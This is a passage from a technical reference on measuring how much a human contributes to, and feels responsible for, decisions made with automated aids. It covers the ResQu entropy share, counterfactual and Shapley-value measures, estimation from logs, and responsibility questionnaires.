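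The ideal inspector must also know how often the machine errs. If an otherwise perfectly rational inspector with poor eyesight wrongly believes that the good machine is no better than he is, his share rises from 12% to 57%, by this reference's calculation. The published 12% is therefore a fair benchmark only for someone who has been told the error rates or has had a real chance to learn them. An analyst who isn't sure what users know should calculate the share under several plausible beliefs and report the range.

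The calculation also makes the less obvious assumption that the inspector's errors are unrelated to the machine's within the defective items and within the intact ones. If both judge by length, they may misjudge the same unusually short defective item, and the inspector will then correct fewer of the machine's mistakes than calculated.

The model also assumes that a mistake has the same consequences whatever the light showed, which is doubtful in many workplaces. A manager may forgive an inspector for a mistake made by following a green light but not for one made by overruling a red light. An inspector who knows this has good reason to follow the light more often.

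Finally, the model does not account for time. It gives the same share to a person who must approve every action and to one who can only veto actions that otherwise go ahead, although the second may have only seconds to react. If an inspector needs five seconds to measure a part but has only two, his sensitivity must be measured at the speed of the line rather than when he is unhurried.

### The share in a single decision

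For a single event, such as the bad part that reached the customer, *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes two other measures: the human share of the information behind the decision, and how reasonable the action was.

The information share compares three estimates of the chance of a defect: one based on the light alone, one based on what the person saw, and one that combines the two correctly. If the combined estimate lies close to the light's and far from the person's own, the person's share is small. The formula uses the Jensen–Shannon distance (D), a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

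Share = D(combined, light alone) / [D(combined, light alone) + D(combined, person alone)]

In Douer and Meyer's example, 20% of cases are signals, the human has a d′ of 1.5 and the machine has a d′ of 2. The machine reports a signal, which by itself implies a 72% chance that there is one. What the human sees, by itself, implies only a 1% chance. Combining the two correctly gives 8%, so the human supplied 79% of the information, even though the machine is generally more accurate. The human dismisses the case and turns out to be wrong, but the decision was reasonable because dismissing such cases is right 92% of the time.

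The same method applies to the inspector's bad part. Suppose he has poor eyesight and the part looked like an average intact one. The chance of a defect is 9% given the green light alone, 29% given his own view alone, and about 5% given both. His share of the information is about 16%, and accepting the part was fully reasonable (these are again this reference's calculations).

The reasonableness score depends on the units of the payoffs, because it compares the exponentials of the expected payoffs. With the experiment's payoffs of 1 and 2 points, rejecting this part would have scored 18%. If the factory multiplied every payoff by ten, which changes nothing about the decision, the score would fall to almost zero. It is safer to report the expected payoffs themselves.

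### Measures based on what would have happened otherwise

Another family of measures is based on a more familiar idea of causation, in which a person is responsible for a result to the extent that acting differently would have changed it. The best-known version, by Chockler and Halpern, defines responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for the person's act to be decisive. Suppose three inspectors examine a part that ships unless all three reject it, and all three accept it. Each inspector's decision would have been decisive only if the other two had rejected the part, so N is 2 and each inspector has a responsibility of one third.

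When an inspector uses a decision aid, this measure always puts his responsibility at 100%, however good the machine is. He has the last word, so his Accept is always decisive and N is zero. If he would have rejected the part under a red light, the green light was decisive too and also scores 100%. Douer and Meyer object that the measure applies only to a known set of actions with a known outcome. It contains no probabilities, so a designer cannot use it to estimate how much a future user is likely to contribute.

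Newer models include probabilities. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) defines the blame for a way of working as how much it raises the probability of a bad outcome compared with a chosen alternative, or zero if it lowers that probability. If the alternative is to copy the light, the inspector who presses at random raises the chance of a wrong decision by 37.5 percentage points, and the clumsy copier raises it by 7.5. The inspector with good eyesight who ignores the light does not raise it. These results match ordinary judgement much better than the ResQu shares of 100%, 47% and 77%, but the method measures only harm, and its results depend on which alternative the analyst picks.

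The same paper has a test on chest X-rays, in which a machine decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a doctor, simulated by a stronger neural network. The system made 158 errors. In 73 of them, the machine decided alone and the doctor would have been right, so the paper holds the machine and the designers of the hand-over rule responsible. In 2, the machine passed the case on and the doctor got it wrong, so the doctor is responsible. In the remaining 83, the machine decided alone but the doctor would have made the same mistake. The paper assigns these to the machine and the designers as well, on the ground that the machine should have passed them on. That may be a sensible rule, but it is a moral standard and not a causal finding, since passing the cases on would not have prevented the errors.

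Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg, in *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, use counterfactuals to predict how much responsibility people will assign. In their simulated commutes, a human and an AI share the driving and arrive late. The model calculates the human's responsibility from how likely the car would have been to arrive on time if the human had made the opposite choice about who should drive, and from how much one would have expected that choice given what the human knew. Its predictions correlated at 0.83 with the average ratings that 50 participants gave the human. For the AI, the time it had spent driving predicted the ratings better than the model did (0.96 against 0.64). Because the researchers fitted the model's weights to those ratings, the model describes people's opinions about responsibility and cannot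 serve as an independent standard for them.

When several parties could each have prevented a result, the analyst also needs a rule for dividing responsibility among them. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each party adds across every order in which the parties could be added. For example, two self-driving cars crash at a snowy junction because neither brakes. Had they braked, the first car would have failed to stop 20% of the time and the second 60%.

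If both cars had braked, the chance of a crash would have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%. If only the second had braked, it would have been 60%, and if only the first had, 20%. The first car's failure to brake therefore adds 48 points if it is counted first (60 − 12) and 80 if it is counted second (100 − 20), an average of 64. The second car's failure adds 8 points if it is counted first (20 − 12) and 40 if it is counted second (100 − 60), an average of 24. The first car's share is larger because it had the better chance of stopping. The two shares add up to 88 points, and the remaining 12 are due to the snow.

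*Who is Responsible?* (2024) applies the Shapley value to safety violations and rescales the shares so that they always add up to 100%. The two cars would then have shares of 73% and 27%. These figures are convenient for ranking the parties, but they don't show the part of the risk that nobody could have removed.

Mu and Najib write about agents in general and do not test their method on people working with decision aids. But their starting point, the difference between what happened and the best the parties could have achieved, addresses a gap in the ResQu model, which does not distinguish an inspector with good eyesight who copies the light from one with poor eyesight who does the same. Each makes 12.5 wrong decisions per 100 items. The inspector with poor eyesight could have reduced that to 12.2 at best, so only 0.3 of the mistakes are due to copying. The inspector with good eyesight could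 have reduced it to 6.8, so 5.7 are due to copying.

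## Measuring what the user contributed in practice

An analyst can calculate a real inspector's share with the same ResQu formula, using only a record of his choices and the lights he saw when he made them. The record doesn't have to show which items were defective, which is useful in a factory, where a bad part may not be returned for months.

### From a log to a percentage

Each log entry should identify the inspector and give the time, the machine's output exactly as the inspector saw it, and the inspector's choice. If the screen also shows how confident the machine is but the log keeps only the colour of the light, the analyst will credit the inspector with choices that the confidence figure prompted. Rerunning old items through the current software causes a similar error, because the new verdicts may differ from those the inspector saw.

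The analyst first discards the period in which the inspector was still learning, since the formula assumes stable habits, and then counts his choices under each light. Suppose his next 50 items came out like this:

| | Red light | Green light | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | 19 | 3 | 22 |
| Accept | 2 | 26 | 28 |
| Total | 21 | 29 | 50 |

He went against the light five times, accepting 2 of the 21 items with a red light and rejecting 3 of the 29 with a green light. The entropy of his decisions is therefore 0.45 bits when the light is red and 0.48 bits when it is green. Weighting these by the number of items gives H(X|Y) = 0.42 × 0.45 + 0.58 × 0.48, or 0.47 bits. He rejected 22 of the 50 items overall, so H(X) is 0.99 bits and his share is 0.47 / 0.99, or 47%.

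The analyst does the same for each inspector before averaging the percentages. Douer and Meyer must have worked this way, because their statistical tests treat each student as a separate data point. The share is undefined for an inspector who made the same choice every time, so the analyst should report the number of these inspectors rather than enter them as 0% or 100%.

Open-ended work, such as writing a report with a chatbot, produces no table of this kind. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) describes CoTrace, a tool that estimates the AI's contribution from the record of the exchange. The tool cannot work from the finished text alone, and the paper presents its scores as estimates, not as a true measure of responsibility. The paper also warns that users who saw their scores may have shifted their own judgements towards them. An analyst who plans to ask inspectors how responsible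 they feel should therefore ask before showing them any percentages.

### Two laboratory experiments

In their first experiment, Douer and Meyer used the lengths of the rectangles to control how well the 60 students could tell good items from defective ones. For half of the students, the lengths of good and defective items overlapped heavily, which limited their sensitivity to 1. For the other half, they overlapped less, which allowed a sensitivity of 2.3. Every student judged 100 items with the poor machine and 100 with the good one. In each set, the first 50 items were practice and only the last 50, which included 20 defective items, counted.

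Each rectangle stayed on the screen for 30 seconds, so the students had plenty of time. It appeared in a different place on each trial, which stopped them from marking a cutoff with a finger. After every choice they learned whether they had been right and how many points they had gained or lost. They received about $12 each, and a higher score gave them a better chance of winning a $29 prize as well.

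The second experiment followed the same procedure with 30 new students, all of whom had poor eyesight. They used the good machine on its normal setting and on the over-cautious one, which shows a red light for 65% of intact items.

Each pair in this table of results gives the measured figure first and the ideal figure second. The gap between cutoffs is the difference between the length at which students began rejecting items under a green light and the length at which they began under a red light. A wide gap means the light strongly influenced them.

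| Eyesight and machine | Share | Gap between cutoffs | Combined sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *First experiment* | | | |
| Poor eyesight, poor machine | 77% / 69% | 1.2 / 1.6 | 1.1 / 1.3 |
| Poor eyesight, good machine | 46% / 12% | 2.0 / 3.9 | 2.0 / 2.3 |
| Good eyesight, poor machine | 85% / 87% | 0.7 / 0.7 | 2.1 / 2.3 |
| Good eyesight, good machine | 60% / 47% | 1.1 / 1.7 | 2.6 / 3.0 |
| *Second experiment* | | | |
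| Poor eyesight, good machine, normal | 43% / 12% | 2.0 / 3.9 | 2.0 / 2.3 |
| Poor eyesight, good machine, over-cautious | 85% / 73% | 0.7 / 5.0 | 1.0 / 1.4 |

Students' share of the responsibility was smaller when the machine was better and larger when their eyesight was better, as the model predicts. The machine had the larger effect. Replacing the poor machine with the good one lowered the share by 31 points for students with poor eyesight and by 25 for those with good eyesight, while better eyesight raised it by 8 points with the poor machine and 14 with the good one. The over-cautious setting made an accurate machine useless to these students. Their combined sensitivity with it was 1.0, no better than their own eyesight allowed.

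Across the six conditions, the ideal and measured shares have a correlation of 0.98, which Douer and Meyer take as evidence that the model predicts behaviour. But two sets of figures can be highly correlated and still differ in value. By this reference's calculation, the straight line that best fits the six pairs gives a measured share of about 44% where the ideal is 12%, and about 88% where the ideal is 87%. The model therefore ranks systems well, but measured shares vary much less than it predicts.

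### Why students with poor eyesight did too much

Students with poor eyesight and a good machine in its normal setting made by far the largest errors. Their ideal cutoffs were +1.95 after a green light and −1.95 after a red one. In the second experiment, their average cutoffs were +1 and −1, so they overruled the machine on much weaker evidence than the ideal cutoffs required.

By this reference's calculation, an inspector with those cutoffs has a share of 47%, close to what both groups scored. He overrules the light on about 97 of every 1,000 items, compared with 16 for the ideal inspector, and is right on only 39 of those 97. He makes about 145 wrong decisions per 1,000 items, about 20 more than if he had always copied the light.

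Douer and Meyer conclude that these students overestimated their own ability compared with the machine's. The students' cutoffs fit this explanation, but choices alone can't show whether they overrated themselves or underrated the machine. The same cutoffs would be correct for someone who knew how good the machine was but believed his own sensitivity was about 1.9 instead of 1, or for someone who judged his own sensitivity accurately but thought the machine's was about 1.2 instead of 2.3 (the 1.9 and 1.2 are this reference's calculations).

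The students may also have had too little experience to learn the true error rate, which the ideal share of 12% assumes they knew. They were told only that the two machines might differ in accuracy. During practice, a student with the good machine would have seen about 29 green lights, two or three of them on defective items. That is hardly enough to tell an error rate of 9% from one of 20%, roughly the rate the students' cutoffs imply.

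Some of the excess could also be noise. The overlap between the lengths sets only an upper limit on sensitivity, and a student who misjudged lengths would have fallen below it. Misjudged lengths and careless clicks both raise the share and make the cutoffs look less extreme than they were. Because every trial had a light, the experiments did not measure what each student could do alone. Anyone repeating them should add a block of trials without the light.

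With the over-cautious setting, the gap between the students' cutoffs was 4.3 too small, a much bigger error than with the normal setting, yet their share was only 12 points too high. Most of the error in the gap came from items that got a green light, which were only a fifth of the total. The ideal cutoff for these items was 4.6, which in practice means never rejecting them. The students' cutoff was 0.6, at which an inspector rejects about 14% of them. For the other items, the students' cutoff was −0.1, close to the ideal of −0.4. Unlike the gap, the share takes into account how often each light appears, which Douer and Meyer reasonably count in favour of their measure.

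### Pooling different people raises the figure

A single share calculated from everyone's combined choices can be badly wrong, though it is tempting to calculate one, especially when a paper publishes only average rates. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2022), a later study, shows the problem. In it, 30 students with poor eyesight did the same task while others watched. With the good machine, their average measured share was 49%. They rejected 85% of defective items and 62% of intact ones after a red light, and 30% and 10% respectively after a green light.

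The calculation below is this reference's own and uses those averages. Of the items with a red light, 82.3% are defective, so the students rejected 0.823 × 85% + 0.177 × 62%, or 81%, of them. The same calculation gives a rejection rate of 12% for items with a green light. The entropies of these two rates are 0.70 and 0.52 bits, and their average, weighted by how often each light appears, is 0.60 bits. The students rejected 41% of all items, which gives an H(X) of 0.98 bits. Dividing 0.60 by 0.98 gives a pooled share of 61%, which is 12 points higher than the average of the individual shares.

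The difference arises because the students had different habits. Suppose one inspector never rejects an item with a green light and another rejects 20% of them. Their entropies are 0 and 0.72 bits, with an average of 0.36. Together they reject 10% of such items, which gives an entropy of 0.47 bits. Pooling counts the difference between the inspectors as uncertainty about what either of them will do. The share goes up because pooling has little effect on H(X): both inspectors reject nearly half of all items, and entropy hardly changes around that point.

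With the poor machine, the same calculation gives 87%, while the reported average is 81%. A share calculated from pooled rates alone is probably too high, and is not comparable with an average of individual shares.

### Too few choices and too few alarms

Calculating a share for each person means working with small tables, which has the opposite effect. *A toolbox for the fast information analysis* (Magri, Whittingstall and colleagues, 2009) explains why in the context of brain recordings. Entropy measures how variable something is, and a short record is unlikely to show the full range of what can happen. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) proves that an entropy calculated from observed frequencies is too low on average. Conditional entropy is underestimated more, as *Information-theoretic analysis of realistic odor plumes* notes, because the observations have to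 be divided among the conditions. For the inspector, H(X|Y) is therefore underestimated more than H(X), so his share comes out too low.

The usual estimate of the small-sample error is the Miller–Madow correction, which *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) gives for tables of counts. With two options and two lights, the light appears to carry 1/(2N ln 2) bits too much information about the choice, where N is the number of choices made. For 50 choices this is 0.014 bits, which lowers a share of 49% by about 2 points. Small samples therefore explain only a little of the 12-point difference between the pooled and individual figures.

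Fifty choices are far too few to judge one person who seldom departs from the light. The ideal inspector with a share of 12% would overrule no lights in nearly half of all blocks of 50 items, and would then score 0%. He would score about 12% if he overruled one light, and between 20% and 25% if he overruled two. His average over many blocks would be about 9%, again by this reference's calculation. The students' 46% is therefore more fairly compared with 9% than with 12%, which makes their excess about 37 percentage points rather than 34.

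Rare alarms make the share even harder to estimate. Suppose an alarm sounds in 2% of cases, and an operator acts on half of the alarms and never acts without one. His true share is 25%. If a record of 50 cases contains a single alarm, his measured share is 0% if he acted on it and undefined if he didn't. The analyst would need about 1,000 cases to see even 20 alarms.

Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* that averaging over more people reduces random scatter but not an error that has the same direction for everyone. More choices per person do reduce that error, and there are two common ways to correct what remains.

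One correction is to shuffle the record so that each choice is paired with the light from some other item. Any remaining association must be due to chance, and the analyst subtracts it from the original figure. The other is to repeat the calculation on halves and quarters of the record and extrapolate the trend to an unlimited number of choices. In simulations of nerve cells, Lorenz and colleagues found that shuffling tended to subtract slightly too much and extrapolation slightly too little, so doing both gives a rough range. Neither method can correct a record that contains only one alarm. In *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets*, the Miller–Madow correction produced impossible negative amounts of information when data were very sparse.

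### A single past decision

In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS reported losses of more than $2 billion from one trader's unauthorised deals. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on a warning from its risk systems. The chief executive and the two heads of the equities business resigned. Douer and Meyer begin their 2023 paper by asking whether the resignations were justified, given that warning systems often raise many false alarms.

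Entropy can't measure the human's share in a single event, because the event provides only one warning and one response, and a single response has no variability. If the machine acted by itself, as when a car brakes without the driver, the human's share is zero. If the human made the choice, the analyst can use the information share and the reasonableness score that Douer and Meyer propose.

In their example from the previous section, an operator whose job is to accept signals and reject noise overrules the machine's report of a signal and turns out to be wrong. The calculation starts with how likely each piece of evidence would be in either case, and combines this with the 20% base rate of signals using Bayes' rule:

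| Evidence | Likelihood if signal | Likelihood if noise | Chance of a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's report | 0.69 | 0.07 | 72% |
| What the operator saw | 0.004 | 0.13 | 1% |
| Both | 0.69 × 0.004 | 0.07 × 0.13 | 8% |

(The last column comes from unrounded likelihoods.) The next step is to measure how far the combined estimate lies from each of the other two. For two sets of probabilities P and Q with an average of M, the Jensen–Shannon distance is

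D(P, Q) = √[½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)]

The sums run over signal and noise, and the distance ranges from 0 to 1. The combined estimate is 0.58 from the machine's and 0.16 from the operator's. The operator's share of the information is 0.58 / (0.58 + 0.16), or 79% using the unrounded distances.

This share describes how useful the evidence would be to someone who combined it perfectly, not what the operator thought. Calculating it also requires a record of what the operator saw. An investigator may be able to measure a returned part again, but can't easily find out what a trader's manager noticed on a particular morning. The share can mislead when both distances are tiny, because 90% then describes a negligible difference. Douer and Meyer therefore advise reporting the two distances as well.

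The share also doesn't measure skill. If a case measures 1.5 standard deviations above the average for noise, it looks like a typical signal to an operator with a sensitivity of 1.5. For a better operator, with a sensitivity of 3, the same case lies exactly halfway between the averages for noise and signal. It therefore provides no information, and this operator's share is zero.

Lawyers could also misread the 79% share as a 79% chance that the operator caused the loss. Civil courts generally award full damages if something more likely than not caused a loss, and no damages otherwise. A share above 50% does not by itself meet that test.

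To judge the action, the analyst calculates the average value of each option. In the example, a correct choice scores 10 points, accepting noise scores −10 and missing a signal scores −20 (the paper once omits the minus sign from −20). With an 8% chance of a signal, accepting is worth 0.08 × 10 − 0.92 × 10 = −8.4 points, and rejecting is worth −0.08 × 20 + 0.92 × 10 = 7.6 points.

A standard model of choice, the softmax function, converts these values into the probability that a sensible person would pick each option. Each probability is proportional to e raised to the option's value, so better options are more likely but close seconds still have a fair chance. The score for reasonableness is the probability of the option the operator picked divided by the probability of the best one:

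Reasonableness = e^(value of chosen option − value of best option)

Rejecting was the best option, so the operator scores 100% even though the case was a signal. Accepting would have scored practically zero.

The formula allows intermediate scores but rarely gives them, as Douer and Meyer acknowledge. In one of their examples, the two options have probabilities of 56% and 44%, so the worse one scores 44/56, or 78%. A difference in value of only 0.24 points therefore lowers the score by 22 percentage points, even though a single mistake can lose 20 points. A difference of 3 points would lower the score to 5%. The analyst also has to decide whose payoffs to use, because a bank and an employee who fears annoying a supervisor may value a false alarm very differently.

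Both measures depend on the evidence available, not on whether anyone examined it. An inspector who pressed Accept without looking at the part would get the same two scores as one who studied it before accepting it, so an investigator also has to find out whether the inspector looked.

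## Asking users how responsible they feel

Researchers usually use a questionnaire to find out how responsible an inspector felt while making his choices, since the log of those choices doesn't show it. A questionnaire is quick and needs no machine records. But questionnaires on responsibility cover very different topics, from use of the machine to fear of punishment, so the scores from two of them may have little in common.

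### Items about using the machine

Douer and Meyer asked their students to rate six statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much) after they had finished with each machine. Q1 and Q2 concern how well the machine and the student could each tell good items from faulty ones. The other four are these, with Q4 and Q5 shortened:

| | Statement | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 | "I used the indications from the classification system to select an action" | Reversed |
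| Q4 | I relied more on the system's indications than on my own ability | Reversed |
| Q5 | The system contributed little, and I could have done about as well without it | As given |
| Q6 | "When aided by this system, a human remains responsible for the classification process" | Kept separate |

Douer and Meyer reversed the answers to Q3 and Q4 (a 2 became a 6), averaged them with Q5 and called the result subjective responsibility. All three statements are about how much the student used the machine, which is also roughly what the measured share captures, and none mentions responsibility. A student who nearly always followed the light should have a low share and, if honest, should agree with Q3 and Q4.

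Across the six experimental conditions, the average ratings and the average measured shares correlated at 0.94. Douer and Meyer conclude that the students judged their own contribution quite accurately. The finding is useful evidence of how well people can report their reliance on a machine, but much weaker evidence that people feel responsible in proportion to what they contribute, because nobody asked the students how responsible they felt. The correlation also comes from only six pairs of averages, which could correlate strongly even if many students misjudged their own share.

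The ratings have the same flaw as the share. A student who pressed buttons at random could truthfully say that he hadn't used the light and would have done as well without it, which would give him the highest possible score for responsibility.

The instructions may also have affected the answers. Douer and Meyer told the students that a factory was considering two machines and that their task was to compare the machines' performance and contribution. A student could agree with Q5 because the machine seemed poor, without thinking about his own role. The students' opinion of the machine (Q1) explained more of the difference in these ratings between conditions than their measured share did.

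Q6 mentions responsibility, but it asks about "a human", and Douer and Meyer treat it as a judgement about another person. A student who agreed with it might have meant that someone still has to press the button, that the factory would blame that person, or that the person's choice still matters. The students also agreed with Q6 less when the machine was good, although the inspector's assigned duty was the same with both machines, so Q6 does not measure duty alone.

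### Items about a whole job

Organisational psychologists have asked employees about responsibility for much longer. *The Job Diagnostic Survey* (Hackman and Oldham, 1974) presented a questionnaire on how the design of a job affects employees. One of its scales measures "experienced responsibility", the degree to which an employee feels personally accountable and responsible for the results of the work. In Hackman and Oldham's theory, employees feel more responsible when they have more freedom to decide how to do the work.

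The scale has six items, which employees rate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 7 (agree strongly). Four concern the employee's own feelings, such as whether they should personally take the credit or blame for the results. The other two concern how most people in the same job feel, on the assumption that people reveal their own feelings when they describe those of others.

Hackman and Oldham tested the survey on 658 employees in 62 jobs and found a reliability of 0.72 for this scale. Reliability here means how closely the items agree with one another, and researchers usually report it as *Cronbach's alpha* (α). If k items have an average correlation of r with each other, then approximately

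α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

An alpha of 0.72 from six items therefore implies an average correlation of only about 0.30. Douer and Meyer report alphas of 0.87 and 0.82 for Q3 to Q5 in their two experiments, which imply average correlations of about 0.69 and 0.60. People will give similar answers to three statements that mean nearly the same thing, so the higher correlations don't make theirs the better measure of responsibility.

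Items on a good scale should also correlate more strongly with each other than with items on other scales. The responsibility items had a correlation of 0.30 with each other, only slightly higher than their typical correlation of 0.23 with items from two other scales, which measure whether the work is meaningful and whether employees know how well they are doing. The items on knowing one's results were much more distinct, with correlations of about 0.44 with each other and 0.17 with items from the other scales. (The figures of 0.30 and 0.44 were calculated for this reference.) Hackman and Oldham consider the separation between the scales adequate, but an analyst shouldn't read much into one person's responsibility score.

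Their survey has better support than most of the newer instruments. Its scores differed between jobs and were related to job features broadly as the theory predicts. *Norms for the Job Diagnostic Survey*, by Oldham, Hackman and Stepina, later gave averages from 6,930 employees in 876 jobs, and some of these averages differ from the 1974 figures. But according to *Job Diagnostic Survey (JDS)*, a page on Paul Spector's website, most users of the survey give only the 15 items on job characteristics and leave out the responsibility scale.

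The main drawback for studying automation is that the items refer to "this job". An inspector may also train new staff and maintain gauges, and his feelings about these duties will affect his score. Changing the wording to "my decisions to accept or reject parts" would solve this, but the published reliability and averages would no longer apply.

Organisational researchers also study *felt accountability*, the expectation that someone may ask you to justify what you did and reward or punish you for it. The 1974 definition combines this with feeling responsible, but a person can have one without the other. An inspector may think a defective part was entirely the machine's fault and still expect to have to explain it to his manager. Another may feel responsible for a defective part that nobody will ever trace to him. A questionnaire needs separate items for each to detect the difference.

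### Separating the meanings of responsibility

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, wrote separate statements for eight meanings of responsibility. About 400 people read descriptions of real defendants and rated an AI program or a human judge that had either advised on bail or decided it. They rated each statement from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). Shortened, the statements are:

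| Meaning | Statement about the judge or program |
|---|---|
| Obligation | Should ensure that the defendant's rights are protected |
| Task | Has the task of protecting them |
| Authority | Has the authority to protect them |
| Power | Has the skills needed to protect them |
| Answerability | Should justify the advice or decision |
| Cause | Made a decision that led to the result |
| Blame or praise | Deserves blame or praise for the result |
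| Liability | Should compensate those harmed |

The answers fell into two groups. People who agreed with one of the first four statements tended to agree with the others, and the same was true of cause, blame, praise and liability. Answerability belonged to neither group. Participants rated humans higher than AI programs on the first four meanings but similarly on cause, blame and liability. A study that asked only "How responsible was the judge?" could therefore find a difference between humans and machines or miss it, depending on which meaning its participants had in mind.

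Responsibility ratings can also depend on what the person is responsible for. Half the participants saw statements about protecting the defendant's rights, and the other half saw statements about preventing further crimes. Ratings were slightly higher for rights on every meaning of responsibility except answerability. Lima and colleagues suggest that a judge controls a defendant's rights fairly directly, while further crimes also depend on the police and the defendant. Similarly, asking the inspector how responsible they feel "for your decisions" differs from asking how responsible they feel "for the quality of parts that reach customers", which also depends on suppliers and worn tools.

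Before the main study, Lima and colleagues watched six people fill in the questionnaire, asked them to put the statements into their own words, and reworded several statements as a result. Such interviews take little effort and can catch misunderstandings that no statistic would reveal. But the questionnaire has only one statement for each meaning of responsibility, which is too few to estimate how reliably each is measured, and participants judged other people and machines, not themselves.

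Faas and colleagues did ask participants about their own responsibility, after the simulated drone flights described earlier. They measured moral responsibility with one statement, "I was responsible for the crash of the drone", and had separate items for cause, knowledge, intention, control, blame and punishment. This is a good range, but some of the labels are imprecise. The statement for moral responsibility does not mention morality, so a participant could agree with it in a purely causal sense. The three items for cause cover both causing the crash and being able to prevent it. Since the last crash was unavoidable, anyone who agreed that they could have prevented it had misjudged the situation. Faas and colleagues do not report the reliability of their scales.

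Other researchers average several meanings of responsibility into one score. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision* uses a five-item scale that covers several concepts, including legal responsibility, accountability, blame and a duty to prevent error. The scale's alpha is 0.949, but the paper rightly warns that high internal consistency does not establish validity.

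The difference between an experiment's conditions can produce a high alpha by itself. Suppose half the participants read about a reviewer with full control and half about one with none, and the first group scores two standard deviations higher on all five items. Even if the items were uncorrelated within each group, their correlation across both groups would be 0.5, which gives an alpha of 0.83. Researchers should therefore calculate alpha separately for each condition.

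Averaging can also hide differences that an employer needs to know about. Suppose one inspector rates his contribution at 2, his duty at 7 and the blame he expects at 6, while another rates all three at 5. Both average 5, but only the first has a serious mismatch between what he contributes and what he may have to answer for.

A single overall question lets people say how responsible they feel without accepting the researcher's definition. But the researcher can't estimate from one answer how much it would change if the person answered again, or tell what the person meant by "responsible". Asking the question alongside several items on each specific meaning of responsibility avoids both problems.

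### One slider or separate ratings

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) had participants read about a bank team whose work had gone wrong. In the team, a person worked with either an AI system or another person. Participants answered on sliders from 0 to 100, with a team member at each end. In three of the four studies, they used separate sliders to show whom the outcome mainly depended on, who was most responsible and who should take most of the punishment. Nyilasy and colleagues averaged the three answers, with alphas from 0.83 to 0.87.

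This average mixes cause, responsibility and punishment, and its units are unclear. The answer to "Who was most responsible?" is one of the two parties, but a slider records an amount. An answer of 70 could mean that the human had 70% of the responsibility, or that the participant was fairly sure the human had more of it than the machine.

The labels at the ends of a slider can change what a score means. The first study had only one slider, and its ends are "I am not responsible" and "I am responsible" in the main text but "You" and the other team member in the appendix. Participants who imagined working with an AI averaged 48, which means they felt moderately responsible if the main text is right, or divided the responsibility almost equally between themselves and the AI if the appendix is right.

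A slider between two parties also cannot show total responsibility. If one inspector would rate himself and the machine at 90 each, and another would rate himself and the machine at 20 each, both inspectors would choose 50 on the slider.

When people rate each party's responsibility separately, they do not treat it as a fixed amount to divide. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, participants' average ratings were 70 for a company, 49 for an AI and 43 for patients, or 162 in total. Rescaling these to add up to 100% would turn the AI's 49 into 30%. A slider between the AI and the patients would have left out the company, which participants considered the most responsible. The AI's average is also misleading because the most common answers were 0, 50 and 100, so researchers should report the distribution of answers as well as the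 average.

In *Who Is to Blame?* (Matsui and Koike, 2021), 319 people played a game in which the player and a virtual agent each had to identify a sound. The game always ended in failure after three rounds, and the player couldn't tell who had made the mistake. Players then rated their own responsibility and the agent's from 0 to 100, with instructions that the two ratings need not add up to 100. They rated themselves as less responsible when the agent looked like a robot than when it looked like an angel, but their ratings of the agents did not differ significantly. A single slider dividing responsibility between player and agent would have shown only a shift from the player towards the robot.

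Faas and colleagues similarly found that having only one available action lowered participants' ratings of their own responsibility but did not significantly change their ratings of the system developer's responsibility. Both studies show why researchers should not assume that when one party loses responsibility, another must gain it, although neither proves that the other party's responsibility stayed exactly the same.

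Separate ratings are therefore the better default. The researcher can calculate shares from them, but cannot recover two separate ratings from one slider. A forced division makes sense when people have to divide something, such as the cost of compensation. It should then include everyone who might have to pay.

### What people have done and what they know

The conditions under which people answer a questionnaire also affect what their answers mean:

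| Study | What respondents had done | What they knew when they answered | Whom they rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackman and Oldham | Their normal job | No particular event | Themselves and others in the same job |
| Douer and Meyer | 100 decisions with a machine | Whether each decision was right | Themselves and "a human" |
| Faas and colleagues | Ten simulated drone flights | The last flight had crashed | Themselves, the system and its developer |
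| Matsui and Koike | A guessing game | They had lost, but not through whose mistake | Themselves and the agent |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | Read a scenario | The team had caused a problem | Themselves or a fictional employee, against a partner |
| Lima and colleagues | Read case descriptions | Whether the defendant had reoffended | A judge or an AI program |

People gave most of these ratings after learning of a failure or other outcome. Someone who has just seen a crash may be reporting guilt or disappointment as well as how they see their own role. None of the studies measured how responsible people felt both before and after the same outcome, so they cannot show how much the outcome changes the answer. Matsui and Koike did measure trust at both points. Participants rated their trust in the agents similarly before the game but differently after it ended in failure.

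An analyst who wants to compare felt responsibility with a measured share should ask users before they learn about any particular mistake, because the share describes many decisions. After an accident, the question should name the event. In a trial with simulated parts, the analyst could measure how seeing results changes users' answers by asking a randomly chosen half of the users before they see their results and the other half afterwards.

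The measured share and the students' answers may also cover different periods. Douer and Meyer calculated the measured share from the last 50 decisions with each machine, but their statements refer to the machine in general, so students could have been thinking of the 50 practice decisions too. A clearer question would begin "In the last 50 decisions".

People who rate several machines also tend to compare them. Students with good eyesight rated the poor machine's ability 5.2 on average if they used it first, but 3.1 if they had already used the good one. Douer and Meyer found no such effect on Q3 to Q5, but studies that compare machines should still vary the order in which people use them, as theirs did.

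Imagined scenarios cost little to run, and researchers can change one detail at a time. But a scenario may give participants the answer to the question they are then asked. In the study of legal decisions, participants read how far the reviewer could inspect and override the AI's work, which a real reviewer would have to work out for himself. The paper acknowledges that their ratings of the reviewer's control may partly reflect how well they had read the scenario.

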